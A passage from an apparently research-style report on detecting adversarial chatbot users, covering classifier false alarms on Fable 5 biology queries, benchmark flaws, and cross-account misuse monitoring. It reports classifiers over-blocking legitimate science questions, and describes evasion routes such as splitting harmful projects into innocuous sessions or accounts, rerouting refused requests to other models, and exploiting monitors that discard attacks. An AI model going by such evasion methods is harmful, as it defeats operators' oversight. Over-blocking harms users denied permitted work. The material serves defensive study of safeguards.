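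Outside tests show how unevenly the flags fell. Vals AI, a model-testing company, ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the score was 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's classifiers had blocked. When Vals AI counted each blocked question as a failure, the score fell to 55.56 percent, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. The difference comes from blocked questions that Opus 4.8 had answered correctly, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37.6 percent of the questions.

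On Vals AI's overall index, the same change in scoring lowered the result only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. A science student would have encountered the classifiers far more often than an average user, who would hardly have noticed them. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, recorded fallbacks on about 8 percent of the tasks in its index, most of them science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks that often involve science, the figure was about 35 percent.

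In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that a revised classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. The company said it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The revised classifier still blocks requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, along with a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless.

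### A review of 133 million exchanges

Anthropic also had to search a large body of past conversations for misuse. From May 2025 to April 2026, its bioweapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges there. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message those people had sent and flag harmful biological content.

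| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | 63% |
| Deliberate testing by others | 378 | 32% |
| Everything else | 62 | 5% |
| Total | 1,197 | 100% |

Staff read all 62 unexplained transcripts and a random sample of 30 from deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations had potentially dual-use content.

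Sonnet 5 may have judged the content of most of these transcripts correctly, since testers write harmful requests on purpose. But the search's precision in finding dangerous people was close to zero. The model had no way to identify weapon requests that came from paid testers. Staff could set aside 95 percent of the flags only because they knew where the conversations came from.

There was still only about 1 flag for every 111,000 exchanges. A judge that looks only for high-risk biological content can evidently have a false positive rate far below 1 percent. This judge's recall is unknown because the staff chose what to read from the transcripts it had flagged. The result also does not give a base rate for the public, since contractors do assigned work and most of their conversations were short.

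### Training on harmless conversations that resemble attacks

A detector trained on hard negatives learns what sincere people in sensitive fields write. Without them, it can do well in training by learning to treat subjects such as poisons or passwords as suspicious. Hard negatives are also a difficult test. In Yan and colleagues' experiments on XGuard-Train, five classifiers that score each turn separately wrongly flagged 14.7 to 22.4 percent of them.

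Anthropic's revision of the Fable 5 classifier used a similar idea. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses of biology in detail, asked a range of experts to comment, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. If the classifier still catches as many attacks as before, and nearly all of the fallbacks were false alarms, the ratio of true to false flags has risen almost sevenfold. Anthropic says the new version still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use content but has not reported its recall.

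Recall matters because an attacker can imitate a permitted use. Each exception for sincere students also makes an attack phrased like a student's question more likely to succeed.

The best hard negatives are harmless conversations that a detector has wrongly flagged, and finding them requires storing people's conversations. Anthropic now stores all traffic to Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. This reduces users' privacy. It also led the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, to decline to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5, because it would have had to hand over its private questions.

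### A cheap filter followed by a careful one

Checking flagged conversations again can reduce false alarms more than improving a single detector. Suppose a lightweight filter flags 95 percent of adversarial conversations and 5 percent of good-faith ones. A more careful judge then confirms 90 percent of the flagged adversarial conversations and 1 percent of the flagged good-faith ones. Together they have a recall of 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 percent, and a false positive rate of 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05 percent. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, their precision is 63 percent.

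Cunningham and colleagues' probe and classifier work roughly this way, and only about 1 in 110 of the queries the probe passed to the classifier would have led to a refusal. Claude Opus 5 uses a probe and a second model in the same way for cybersecurity, and its users see fewer fallbacks on that subject than Fable 5's users did.

The gain depends on the judge and the filter making different errors. If the judge confirmed 20 percent of the good-faith conversations it received, the combined false positive rate would be 1 percent and precision would fall to 8 percent. The judge is most likely to confirm false alarms involving the nurse or the security analyst, whose conversations resemble attacks even on a careful reading.

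A second check can also discard real attacks. Anthropic uses two stages to monitor how its own staff's AI systems behave, which is a different task from screening chatbot users. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the second stage reduced false positives about 185-fold but in two cases lost most of the true positives. The blogger thinks this is probably acceptable if the losses are random, because repeated misconduct would still be detected. If the losses follow a pattern, an attacker could learn to use the kinds of attack that the second stage discards.

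### Different thresholds for different subjects

An operator can also require more evidence on some subjects than on others. Suppose that a missed attack costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*. If the risk score *p* is an accurate probability, flagging is worthwhile when the expected cost of letting the conversation continue is higher:

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed attack is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 9 percent. If it is 10,000 times as bad, which is plausible for a biological weapon, the threshold is 0.01 percent. The policy can then make sense even if nearly all flags are false, as long as a false alarm does the user little harm. This is the strongest argument for Anthropic's caution with Fable 5.

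If an operator sets lower thresholds for subjects where an attack would do more harm, more false alarms will fall on clinicians and biology students, who discuss those subjects every day and already get most of the false alarms. The operator could instead give every subject the same false positive rate. That would be fairer to them, but it would miss more attacks in the subjects where attacks do the most damage.

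Separate thresholds also require separate data. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article about Schirmer and colleagues' work, points out that a false alarm rate measured on a limited set of examples can be lower than the real one by chance. Dividing the data by subject makes each set smaller. If a detector flags none of 200 conversations with clinicians, its real false alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent.

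### Verified access for professionals

Verification adds information that a transcript can't provide. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to several Claude models with less restrictive biology safeguards. Suppose 60 percent of sincere researchers would pass such a check, but only 3 percent of attackers. Passing it would then reduce the odds that a user is an attacker by a factor of 20, from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000. An unchanged detector would have even lower precision among verified users than among everyone else, which is a good reason to relax it for them.

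Verification does little for people with no professional credential to show, such as students, novelists or patients trying to understand a diagnosis. Someone in distress may also be unwilling to give a name. Some groups also get access late. When Fable 5 launched, for example, Anthropic planned to admit only a small number of biology researchers at first.

Relaxing safeguards for a trusted group is also risky if the operator doesn't know who is in it. The contractors' exchanges went unchecked because a marker for internal use switched off blocking and logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many couldn't have screened out even a less sophisticated person seeking a weapon.

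Even a reliable check of a person's profession doesn't establish their purpose. The users in Anthropic's five published biology cases were working scientists, so some of them could probably have passed.

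## How detectors are tested and what their scores leave out

Researchers measure a detector's recall and false positive rate on a test set of conversations, each labeled adversarial or good-faith. If these conversations differ from those a chatbot has in real use, the measured rates can be far from the real ones.

### Where the conversations come from

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) introduced MHJ (Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks), the dataset of human-written attacks on which Sheta and colleagues tested their gradient detector. Hired experts attacked models through an ordinary chat window, and the published dataset includes only the 537 successful conversations, which contain 2,912 user messages. Software can produce far more attacks. X-Teaming, a system of cooperating language models, generated the 30,695 in XGuard-Train, which cover 13 categories of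 harm.

The good-faith conversations used to test detectors come from real logs or from a language model that imitates users. WildChat, a common source of real logs, contains a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026).

Real logs contain attacks too. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues had a language model answer messages from WildChat, read the 1,200 or so that got toxic answers, and found 54 jailbreaks among them. Any jailbreak that didn't get a toxic answer would have stayed in their good-faith data. Sheta and colleagues also noticed jailbreak templates in their WildChat sample but kept them as good-faith examples, so some of the alarms they counted as false were presumably correct.

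Everything written by someone hired to attack the chatbot is labeled adversarial. Human annotators, safety classifiers or a language model label other conversations based on their text.

### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked

The table compares four test sets. The last column gives the F1 score of a useless detector that flags every conversation.

| Detector tested | Attacks | Good-faith conversations | Share of attacks | F1 for flagging everything |
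|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDream (main test) | XGuard-Train | Written by GPT-4o | About 50% | 0.67 |
| Hierarchical transformer | 5,856 from 14 sources | 8,182, over half machine-written | 42% | 0.59 |
| Gradient detector | 537 from MHJ | 2,000 from WildChat | 21% | 0.35 |
| DeepContext | 210 from six collections | 800 from four other collections | 21% | 0.34 |

A detector's F1 rises with the share of attacks in the test set, even if the detector stays the same. DeepContext's F1 of 0.84 would be about 0.88 if attacks made up 42 percent of its test set. A detector that flagged every conversation would score 0.85 on Sheta and colleagues' test set of MHJ attacks and 183 generated conversations. With WildChat conversations in place of the generated ones, it would score 0.35, which is also the best F1 they report for Llama Guard 3. Attacks are far rarer in real traffic than in any of these test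 sets, so a detector's precision would be much lower there.

Equally poor detectors can also get very different scores. *GuardNet* (2026) reports an F1 of 0 for a detector from the company ProtectAI on requests from JailbreakBench, which means it caught no harmful requests. Albrethsen and colleagues report an F1 of 0.54 on the same benchmark for a ProtectAI detector, possibly another version. Its precision was 50 percent, no better than random flagging if half the requests were harmful.

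Results also depend on what each test set treats as harm. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, ran Llama Guard 3 on 15 test sets. The model's F1 score ranged from 0.01 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty to 0.87 on a general benchmark. Llama Guard may never have learned to treat false claims about territory as harmful.

### Attempts, successes and other labels

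Some datasets label any attempt to manipulate the chatbot as a jailbreak, while others use the label only for attempts that succeed. Hu and colleagues combined both kinds of data for the hierarchical transformer and kept each source's own definition, so a failed attempt can count as a jailbreak in one part of the data and as safe in another.

An operator who wants to find attackers needs to know how many attempts a detector catches, including failed attempts, because a user who fails may try again. MHJ can't provide this figure because it contains only successful attempts.

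The choice of attacks can noticeably change a detector's score. When Sheta and colleagues ran Crescendo attacks on 200 harmful goals, 51 runs ended in a technical error, and their records contained only the goal, written as a single blunt request. Including these runs would have raised the detector's AUROC on single messages from 0.50 to 0.59.

Measures of timing also depend on labels. SafeDream's average lead changes with the number of classifiers that must agree, and Yan and colleagues cite earlier work that found no consensus on how to judge whether a jailbreak has succeeded.

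Automatic labels can differ widely from one method to another. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) applied two methods to 1.5 million user messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, logs collected mainly from a site where people compare chatbots. One method searches for phrases typical of insults, threats, jailbreaks and similar pressure on the chatbot. The other uses the harassment and hate categories of OpenAI's moderation filter.

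The paper's counts imply that the two methods gave the same verdict on 97.2 percent of messages. But each method passes nearly everything, so they would agree on 96.8 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.9721 − 0.9683) / (1 − 0.9683) = 0.12

The phrase list flagged 31,755 messages and the filter flagged 16,484, but the two sets had only 3,240 messages in common. Jailbreak commands often contain nothing toxic, so the filter misses them, while many of the messages it flags are requests for toxic content that don't attack the chatbot. If a researcher used one method to label a test set, most of the messages the other method flagged would count as false alarms.

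### Clues that have nothing to do with intent

A detector can score well by recognising where a conversation comes from instead of what the user wants. To make this harder, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation for each attack, similar in length and on the same topic as the attack's first message. A detector could still have recognised these conversations by GPT-4o's writing style.

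The researchers' own experiments suggest that style alone wasn't enough. A version of the detector that processed each turn separately had an AUROC of 0.52, hardly better than guessing. The full version's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.63 when they shuffled the turns, although shuffling doesn't change the wording.

SafeDream's false positive rate leaves out some of the hardest cases because of how its harmless conversations were checked. If any of the three classifiers used for labelling flagged any turn, GPT-4o had to write the conversation again. This removed the good-faith conversations that safety classifiers flag, which are also the ones most likely to cause false alarms.

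Conversation length can be a clue too, and it accounted for most of PsychoPass's apparent accuracy. In DeepContext's test set, the median attack had 7 turns and the median good-faith conversation had 4, so a rule that flagged every conversation of seven turns or more would catch at least half of the attacks. Each collection in the set supplied only attacks or only good-faith conversations, so the two groups probably differed in subject and format as well. For example, a quarter of the good-faith conversations involved function calling.

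Several such differences can occur together. The generated conversations on which Sheta and colleagues' detector did so well were polished, but they were also mostly two turns long. The researchers matched their WildChat sample to the lengths of the attacks, so the detector's much worse result on WildChat can't be attributed to style alone.

A detector's training data may also have included the test material. The ProtectAI detector that scored 0 in *GuardNet* had a perfect F1 of 1 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten safety classifiers and reports a 57.2 percent drop in performance on newly written prompts. It suggests training on the test material as a possible cause, but the new prompts may also have been harder.

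Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that shared a first or last user message with the training data, along with other partial copies. This prevents the detector from succeeding by memorising texts, but the training and test sets still contain the same kinds of attack. Hassan and colleagues tested BAGEL more strictly, using only sources absent from its training data. This harder test may partly explain its poor results.

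### Attackers who can't react

Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who adapts to the chatbot's replies, but they test their detector on fixed transcripts. Recall on transcripts probably overstates how many determined attackers a detector would stop, because a real attacker can try another route after being blocked. The attacking program did this in TurnGate's live tests.

Transcripts also leave out how sincere users react to a mistaken refusal. A nurse might explain why they need the information, and a good system would then help. A transcript can show that the detector flagged the nurse, but not whether the nurse eventually got an answer.

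### How detectors age

Attackers change their methods, so a detector's recall can fall after its release. To measure this, researchers need dated conversations. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that results can be invalid if the training data include examples from after the test period, and that data collected at a single point in time can't show how a detector's performance changes, however researchers divide the data.

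Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector they trained on the first month's data missed 0.2 percent of attacks at the start and 5.5 percent nine months later. They also retrained it weekly on its own classifications, without new human labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, recall was 99.7 percent with this retraining and 95.8 percent without it. Retraining on correct labels instead gave no better results.

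Retraining a detector on its own labels works only if attacks change slowly. If a new technique appears, the detector may label it harmless and then train on that wrong label. The researchers therefore added a check that doesn't depend on past attacks. It separates a suspected jailbreak from the harmful question it carries, tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful questions, and flags it if the replies contain at least five kinds of harm. The check missed more attacks overall than the retrained detector, but it caught some new ones that the detector had missed.

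About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are simulated. The researchers took 76 templates from a website where people voted on jailbreaks. They drew ten a day at random, favouring those that were popular or quickly gaining votes, and paired each with a harmful request. The measured decline therefore depends partly on their assumptions about how jailbreaks spread.

Ming and colleagues report results for a detector that the security company Sangfor, where two of them work, released on 30 March 2026. Sangfor collected threats that got past the detector between April and June. On six of these, its F1 ranged from 0.22 to 0.84, compared with 0.77 to 0.94 on six general benchmarks. The researchers chose the threats because the detector handled them badly, so the results don't show its average decline.

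Even the 0.84 score on role-play messages is misleading, because the detector caught 97 percent of the harmful ones but also flagged 67 percent of the harmless ones.

After six rounds of retraining, the F1 score for misinformation about territorial sovereignty rose from 0.22 to 0.99. Scores on the general benchmarks changed by about 0.03 at most, so an operator who watched only those benchmarks would have missed both the weakness and its repair.

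Neither study measured how the performance of multi-turn attack detectors changes over time. Piet and colleagues used only single messages, and Sangfor's system handles at most one message and its reply.

### The missing data on real transitions

Almost no public data come from real people whose purpose changed during a conversation. MHJ used hired experts and X-Teaming used software, and in both the goal from the start was to attack. Most tests therefore measure how well a detector finds a purpose that was hidden all along.

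If a user starts out sincere and later turns adversarial, an alarm raised before the change is a false alarm rather than an early detection. A test set without such users can't be used to measure this error, so a detector that flags ordinary openings too readily will score better on it than it should.

In about an eighth of the attacks in their test set, Hu and colleagues insert an adversarial message late in a harmless exchange. This artificial substitute for a real transition makes it clear which turn is the adversarial one, but the inserted message doesn't follow from the conversation. A security trainer who sees a convincing sample and thinks of someone to fool would probably ask for something closely related to that sample. The artificial break may therefore be easier to detect than a real one.

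Zeng and colleagues examined when hostile messages occur in real logs. Jailbreak phrases were concentrated in the first user message, while insults and threats built up later. Many of the jailbreaks were copies, with only 2,199 distinct texts among 6,403 flagged messages. People who open with a ready-made jailbreak presumably planned to use it.

The later hostility seems to come more from frustration than from a turn to adversarial use. With 20 of 23 models, users were more likely to be hostile just after the chatbot had apologised, although this doesn't show that the apologies caused the hostility.

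These results don't show that real changes of purpose are rare. The conversations average fewer than two user messages, which leaves little room for a change. The phrase list would also miss a polite request like the fifth message of the phishing example. The researchers checked 29 messages that neither method had flagged and found four missed cases. The logs date from April to August 2023, and many users were there to test chatbots.

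Chatbot companies have much more suitable traffic, but Piet and colleagues note that privacy restrictions keep outside researchers from testing on it. Scrambled internet addresses like those in WildChat help researchers follow users over time, but even complete logs don't record motives. Researchers could ask consenting users soon after a conversation what they had wanted, though someone who had turned to fraud would have good reason to lie.

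### A sound test protocol

A fair test of the phishing example would match each attack with conversations of the same length by real security trainers. In some, the trainer should ask for a message to a contractor who has agreed to take part, and in some, the trainer should reword a request after a mistaken refusal. *Useless but Safe?* offers a model for the refusals because human annotators validated the contexts that give its simulated users innocent purposes. Simulated users may have a recognisable style, so researchers should report results on real logs separately.

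The labels should record attempts and harmful replies separately for each turn. Miah and colleagues use a five-point scale that similarly separates conversations heading towards harm from requests that would be harmful to answer in the ordinary way. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a way to label real traffic. A language model judges each conversation without seeing the detector's result, and independent reviewers then examine the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree.

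*Persona Guardrail* also puts all variants of an attack in either the data used to improve the detector or the test set, never both. Researchers should go further by leaving at least one whole type of attack out of training and testing only on conversations more recent than the training data.

People and software should then attack the chatbot while the detector is running, making the same number of attempts against each detector. Sincere participants should use the same system for real tasks. The share who finish, including those who first have to explain themselves after a mistaken block, would show how much the detector hinders them.

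The main result should be recall at a fixed, low false positive rate, such as 0.1 percent, measured over whole conversations. Measuring such a low rate requires many good-faith conversations. If a detector wrongly flags *k* of them, the typical relative error in the estimated rate is about 1/√*k*. At a rate of 0.1 percent, DeepContext's 800 good-faith conversations would give less than one false alarm on average, too few to measure the rate. With 10,000 conversations, the expected number is 10 and the error is about 32 percent, which falls to about 16 percent with 40,000.

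Researchers should also report the false positive rate for each group of users at the same threshold, which neither Hu and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues do. The groups should include clinicians, security staff, novelists, people in distress and non-native speakers, each with a large enough sample. Chat logs rarely record a user's profession or first language, so researchers would have to recruit people from these groups and ask them to use the chatbot for their own purposes.

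## Patterns across conversations and accounts

The fifth message of the phishing example stands out because the first four are in the same conversation. Suppose the user instead saves the sample from turn 4, opens a new chat and asks for a friendly greeting to the person they want to deceive. The first chat looks like preparation for a course and the second like ordinary correspondence. A detector that reads one conversation at a time has little reason to flag either chat, and the user can combine the two texts without the chatbot's help.

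### Harmful projects made of ordinary tasks

The August 2026 survey by Li and colleagues found that how an attacker spreads a harmful intention determines whether it shows in a single turn, in a session or only across sessions. Chatbot companies' misuse reports include real cases that show only across sessions. In September 2026, Anthropic described someone in Iran who built surveillance malware using free accounts in 16 organisations, each with a single member. Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests. Its safeguards were less consistent when the same person asked for harmless-looking pieces of web development in later, smaller sessions.

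Sometimes no single request is suspicious, even on a careful reading. A procurement manager in Moscow asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which are everyday office work. Together, the requests supported a plan to get goods around European trade controls.

In another of Anthropic's cases, a studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude used about 4,700 invented personas to talk with at least 25,000 users. These users were the victims, so a detector looking for adversarial users would have examined them rather than the studio. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed how the studio made money or that the users believed they were talking to humans.

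Attackers also divide work between accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a group of Korean-language accounts that each kept to one technical job, such as setting up a private network or converting a browser extension. OpenAI says much of the activity it investigates falls into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or changing code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. To avoid disrupting everyday users, it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

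Some operations extend beyond any one company's records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Anthropic found a reseller that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Companies can partly fill the gaps in their records by publishing what they find. After reading one of Anthropic's reports, OpenAI recognised the people behind an influence operation as a group it had disrupted a year earlier.

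### Which records investigators link

Much of the evidence that several accounts belong together comes from outside the conversations. OpenAI noticed that many of the Korean-language accounts were active in the same narrow periods. In another case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. Anthropic traced the logins of one suspicious account to the same internet relays used by a large group of accounts it had already banned.

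Anthropic also compares each account's activity with typical use, looking for signs such as sudden spikes, and checks its own records against published security research. It watches social media and hacker forums for people who discuss misusing its models.

These links can have innocent explanations, as can the warning signs within a conversation. A company's employees may share one internet connection and all start work at nine. A journalist may hide their location and use a private email service for safety. Such links are better evidence that accounts are connected than that their users mean harm. Anthropic searched activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 biology research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

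### Counting flags on an account

The simplest way to combine weak evidence is to count an account's flags, whether they come from classifiers or from a model's assessment of its own conversations. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes such a system for businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. OpenAI sorts their requests by risk. If a business repeatedly reaches high risk levels, OpenAI returns errors and sends a warning email. If the high-risk requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the business loses access to the model.

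An invented example shows what counting flags can and can't do. Suppose an ordinary user, a nurse and an attacker each have 100 conversations. The detector flags 1 percent of the ordinary user's conversations. It flags 8 percent of the nurse's because they often concern overdoses. Of the attacker's conversations, 60 are ordinary, and the detector flags 1 percent of those. The other 40 are adversarial, but they are cut into pieces so innocuous that the detector flags only 20 percent of them. The table assumes that each person's flags are independent.

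| Person | Average number of flags | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 1 | 63% | 0.3% |
| Attacker | 8.6 | Over 99% | 95% |
| Nurse | 8 | Over 99% | 91% |

Reviewing every account with at least one flag would mean reviewing most ordinary users. Requiring five flags excludes nearly all of them and still catches the attacker, even though the detector misses four out of five of the attacker's adversarial conversations. But it also catches the nurse almost as often as the attacker, because counting flags filters out only random errors, not those with a lasting cause such as a person's job.

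Flag counts also grow with use. A hospital that gives a chatbot to 5,000 employees will collect more flags in a day than one person does in a year, so an operator has to compare flags with the number of conversations. OpenAI recommends that businesses give each user a code made by scrambling their email address or internal user number. OpenAI can then find and block one person without learning their name or cutting off everyone else.

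### Finding patterns without reading everything

Counting flags wouldn't find the procurement manager, whose requests may never have raised one. Finding a project like that requires comparing what the conversations are about, and people can't read them all.

Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation to look for harmful uses of computers. A language model first condenses each interaction into a short summary. It then analyses the summaries together for signs of a problem with the account as a whole, such as an automated propaganda campaign whose individual posts look harmless. Applied to the divided phishing example, the first step might produce "planned a security course and wrote a practice phishing email" and "wrote a greeting to a named person". The second step could link the two, but only if the first step had kept the name. A summary such as "helped with a letter" would omit the evidence.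 The model has to select the details for each summary without information about the other conversations.

Anthropic also groups conversations from many users into broad topics, which lets analysts see how common a use is without opening individual chats. This can reveal that many accounts have started asking for similar dating profiles. It is less useful for finding one person whose tasks span several topics, because those tasks would be put in different groups.

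### Where human investigators come in

At OpenAI, trained reviewers assess the accounts and conversations that automated systems flag. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems may miss intent or nuance. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer investigation.

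One of Anthropic's biology cases shows what a person can add. In May 2026, a user asked for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread, to study how it might become more transmissible and better at evading immunity. A classifier blocked every exchange about the proposal, so the safeguard had succeeded by the usual measures.

Staff investigated further because the application mentioned a military research institute. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Investigators noticed and learned that the platform now sent sensitive requests elsewhere. A detector that scores each conversation separately could have produced the first block but none of the later findings.

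The companies' reports are good evidence that linking conversations uncovers operations that single-conversation detectors miss. The reports are little help in estimating how many, because the companies publish selected successes and can't count the operations they overlook. Anthropic also uses its cases to argue for keeping customers' data, so it has an interest in how readers interpret them.

### Keeping conversations for longer

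A company can compare a conversation with earlier ones only if it has kept them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason for the 30-day storage the company introduced with Claude Fable 5. OpenAI likewise keeps logs of business customers' use for up to 30 days by default to monitor for abuse. Thirty days is a compromise that covers an attacker who works through a project in two weeks but may miss one who leaves six weeks between tasks.

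A flag can make a company store a conversation for much longer. Anthropic keeps a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as a violation, and keeps the scores from those systems for up to seven years. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of good-faith conversations, about 10,000 of every million such conversations could be stored for two years. Many would come from clinicians and others whose conversations are prone to false alarms and are often also the most private.

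Linking conversations means processing those of people who have done nothing suspicious, since it's impossible to tell in advance which conversations are part of an attack. Summaries and limits on staff access reduce the number of strangers who read private messages, but cautious users still have a reason to avoid asking about an illness or a violent partner. None of the companies' reports measures how often this happens.

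### When the account isn't the person

Account-level monitoring assumes that all of an account's conversations come from one person. One account in Anthropic's biology cases belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. A summary of the whole account would have mixed that customer's work with everyone else's.

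Stolen access can make an innocent customer look like an attacker. Businesses connect their software to Claude with a secret key, and a French-speaking political hacker used stolen keys for a month. The hacker's requests were mixed with the owners' requests, so the attacks appeared in the provider's records as the owners' activity. A milder version of this problem can occur when a family shares one login and a teenager's experiments with jailbreaks make the system more restrictive with a parent.

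Some people don't know that their messages are in the records. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, secretly passed almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude over ten days, using thousands of fraudulent accounts. Those customers thought they were using Moonshot's model. An investigator who correctly identified the accounts as fraudulent could still be wrong about nearly everyone whose messages passed through them.

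Linking accounts can also make harmless conversations look suspicious. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group in Russia that was developing software for attack drones, and eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work. The links helped investigators understand who the group was. But if a system had raised the risk score of every conversation on all nine accounts, it would have cast suspicion mostly on harmless tasks.

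### Customers whose data the provider may not keep

Hospitals, banks and law firms often can't let a chatbot company store their conversations. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, the company deletes a customer's messages and the replies once it has processed them. Its safety systems can then check each interaction but can't compare it with earlier ones. Attackers know this, and the platform in the chikungunya case used such a service to hide its content.

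*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) announces Private Safety Processing. The customer's conversations stay on computers the customer controls, or are stored on OpenAI's computers in encrypted form, with the customer holding the keys. Automated systems compare related interactions where the conversations are stored and send OpenAI only the category and severity of the suspected misuse. The customer receives the full alert, can investigate it, and may show OpenAI the conversations to appeal.

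The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes a company representative on requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. A customer that is a security firm testing a client's network with permission can check the alert and explain the requests. This is an advantage over a system in which OpenAI's staff would have to guess.

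The arrangement works less well when the customer is the attacker. OpenAI knows only that a system flagged, for example, severe cyber misuse, and the suspect has the evidence and no reason to share it. OpenAI's staff can't read the messages to find out whether the alert was a mistake or whether another customer is working on a different part of the same project. For severe risks, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a specific customer for certain models, and its staff may then read conversations that its classifiers flag. But it must first give the customer written notice, which would also warn an attacker.

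Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic will let businesses store their Claude logs themselves, hold the encryption keys and choose fully automated review. Until the system is available to them, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. This interim arrangement relaxes the 30-day retention rule and temporarily gives up the comparisons the rule was meant to allow.

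Private Safety Processing doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, so a bank can get more privacy from OpenAI's staff than a person who discusses their debts with ChatGPT at home.

### Remembering past flags

A system can also store its conclusions about a conversation instead of the full text. OpenAI does this when conversations suggest a risk of suicide, self-harm or violence towards others. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier conversations. ChatGPT uses them for a limited time, and only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

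In OpenAI's tests of risks that emerged across several conversations, the updates improved safe responses by 52 percent for harm to others and 39 percent for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so the figures don't show how often the model still failed. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contained errors. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes. That is reassuring for most people, but an average over everyday chats can't show how ChatGPT treats the few users it has mistaken notes about.

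The statistical case for remembering flags is strong if a person's purpose tends to stay the same across conversations. Suppose that 1 user in 1,000 is adversarial in every conversation and the rest never are. At the error rates of Claude's self-assessment, a user flagged once has a 7.2 percent chance of being adversarial, as calculated earlier. If errors are independent and the system remembers the first flag, a flag in a second conversation raises that chance to 86 percent.

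The nurse's false alarms tend to recur, so a second flag adds little information, but a system that assumes the flags are independent would treat it as near proof of bad intent. People's intentions also change, so someone who tried a jailbreak out of curiosity last spring may have a sincere question about medicines today.

Memory also most affects people who keep the same account. A determined attacker can open another account, as the operator of the chikungunya platform did, and start without a record unless investigators connect the two. A novelist with years of saved conversations is unlikely to do that, and may not be able to opt out either. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that turning off the memory feature doesn't stop OpenAI from using earlier conversations for safety.

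### How a flag could expire

Past flags could lose weight gradually. If *a*ᵢ is the age of the *i*-th flag in days and *h* is the number of days in which a flag loses half its weight, the account's total is:

*S* = 2^(−*a*₁/*h*) + 2^(−*a*₂/*h*) + …

With *h* = 30, a single flag counts for 1 on the first day, 0.5 after a month and 0.125 after three months, so the curious jailbreaker soon has an almost clean record. But a nurse whom the detector wrongly flags once a week would approach a total of 6.7 and stay near it for as long as they kept the job. Expiry therefore does almost nothing for people whom the detector regularly misjudges.

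The same mistake can cause repeated false flags, so when a reviewer finds one, the system should delete it and any earlier flags with the same cause. The system could also restrict each flag to one kind of harm, so that a question about overdoses doesn't affect a later request for help with a computer network. However, this makes it harder to recognise an attacker whose project spans both subjects.

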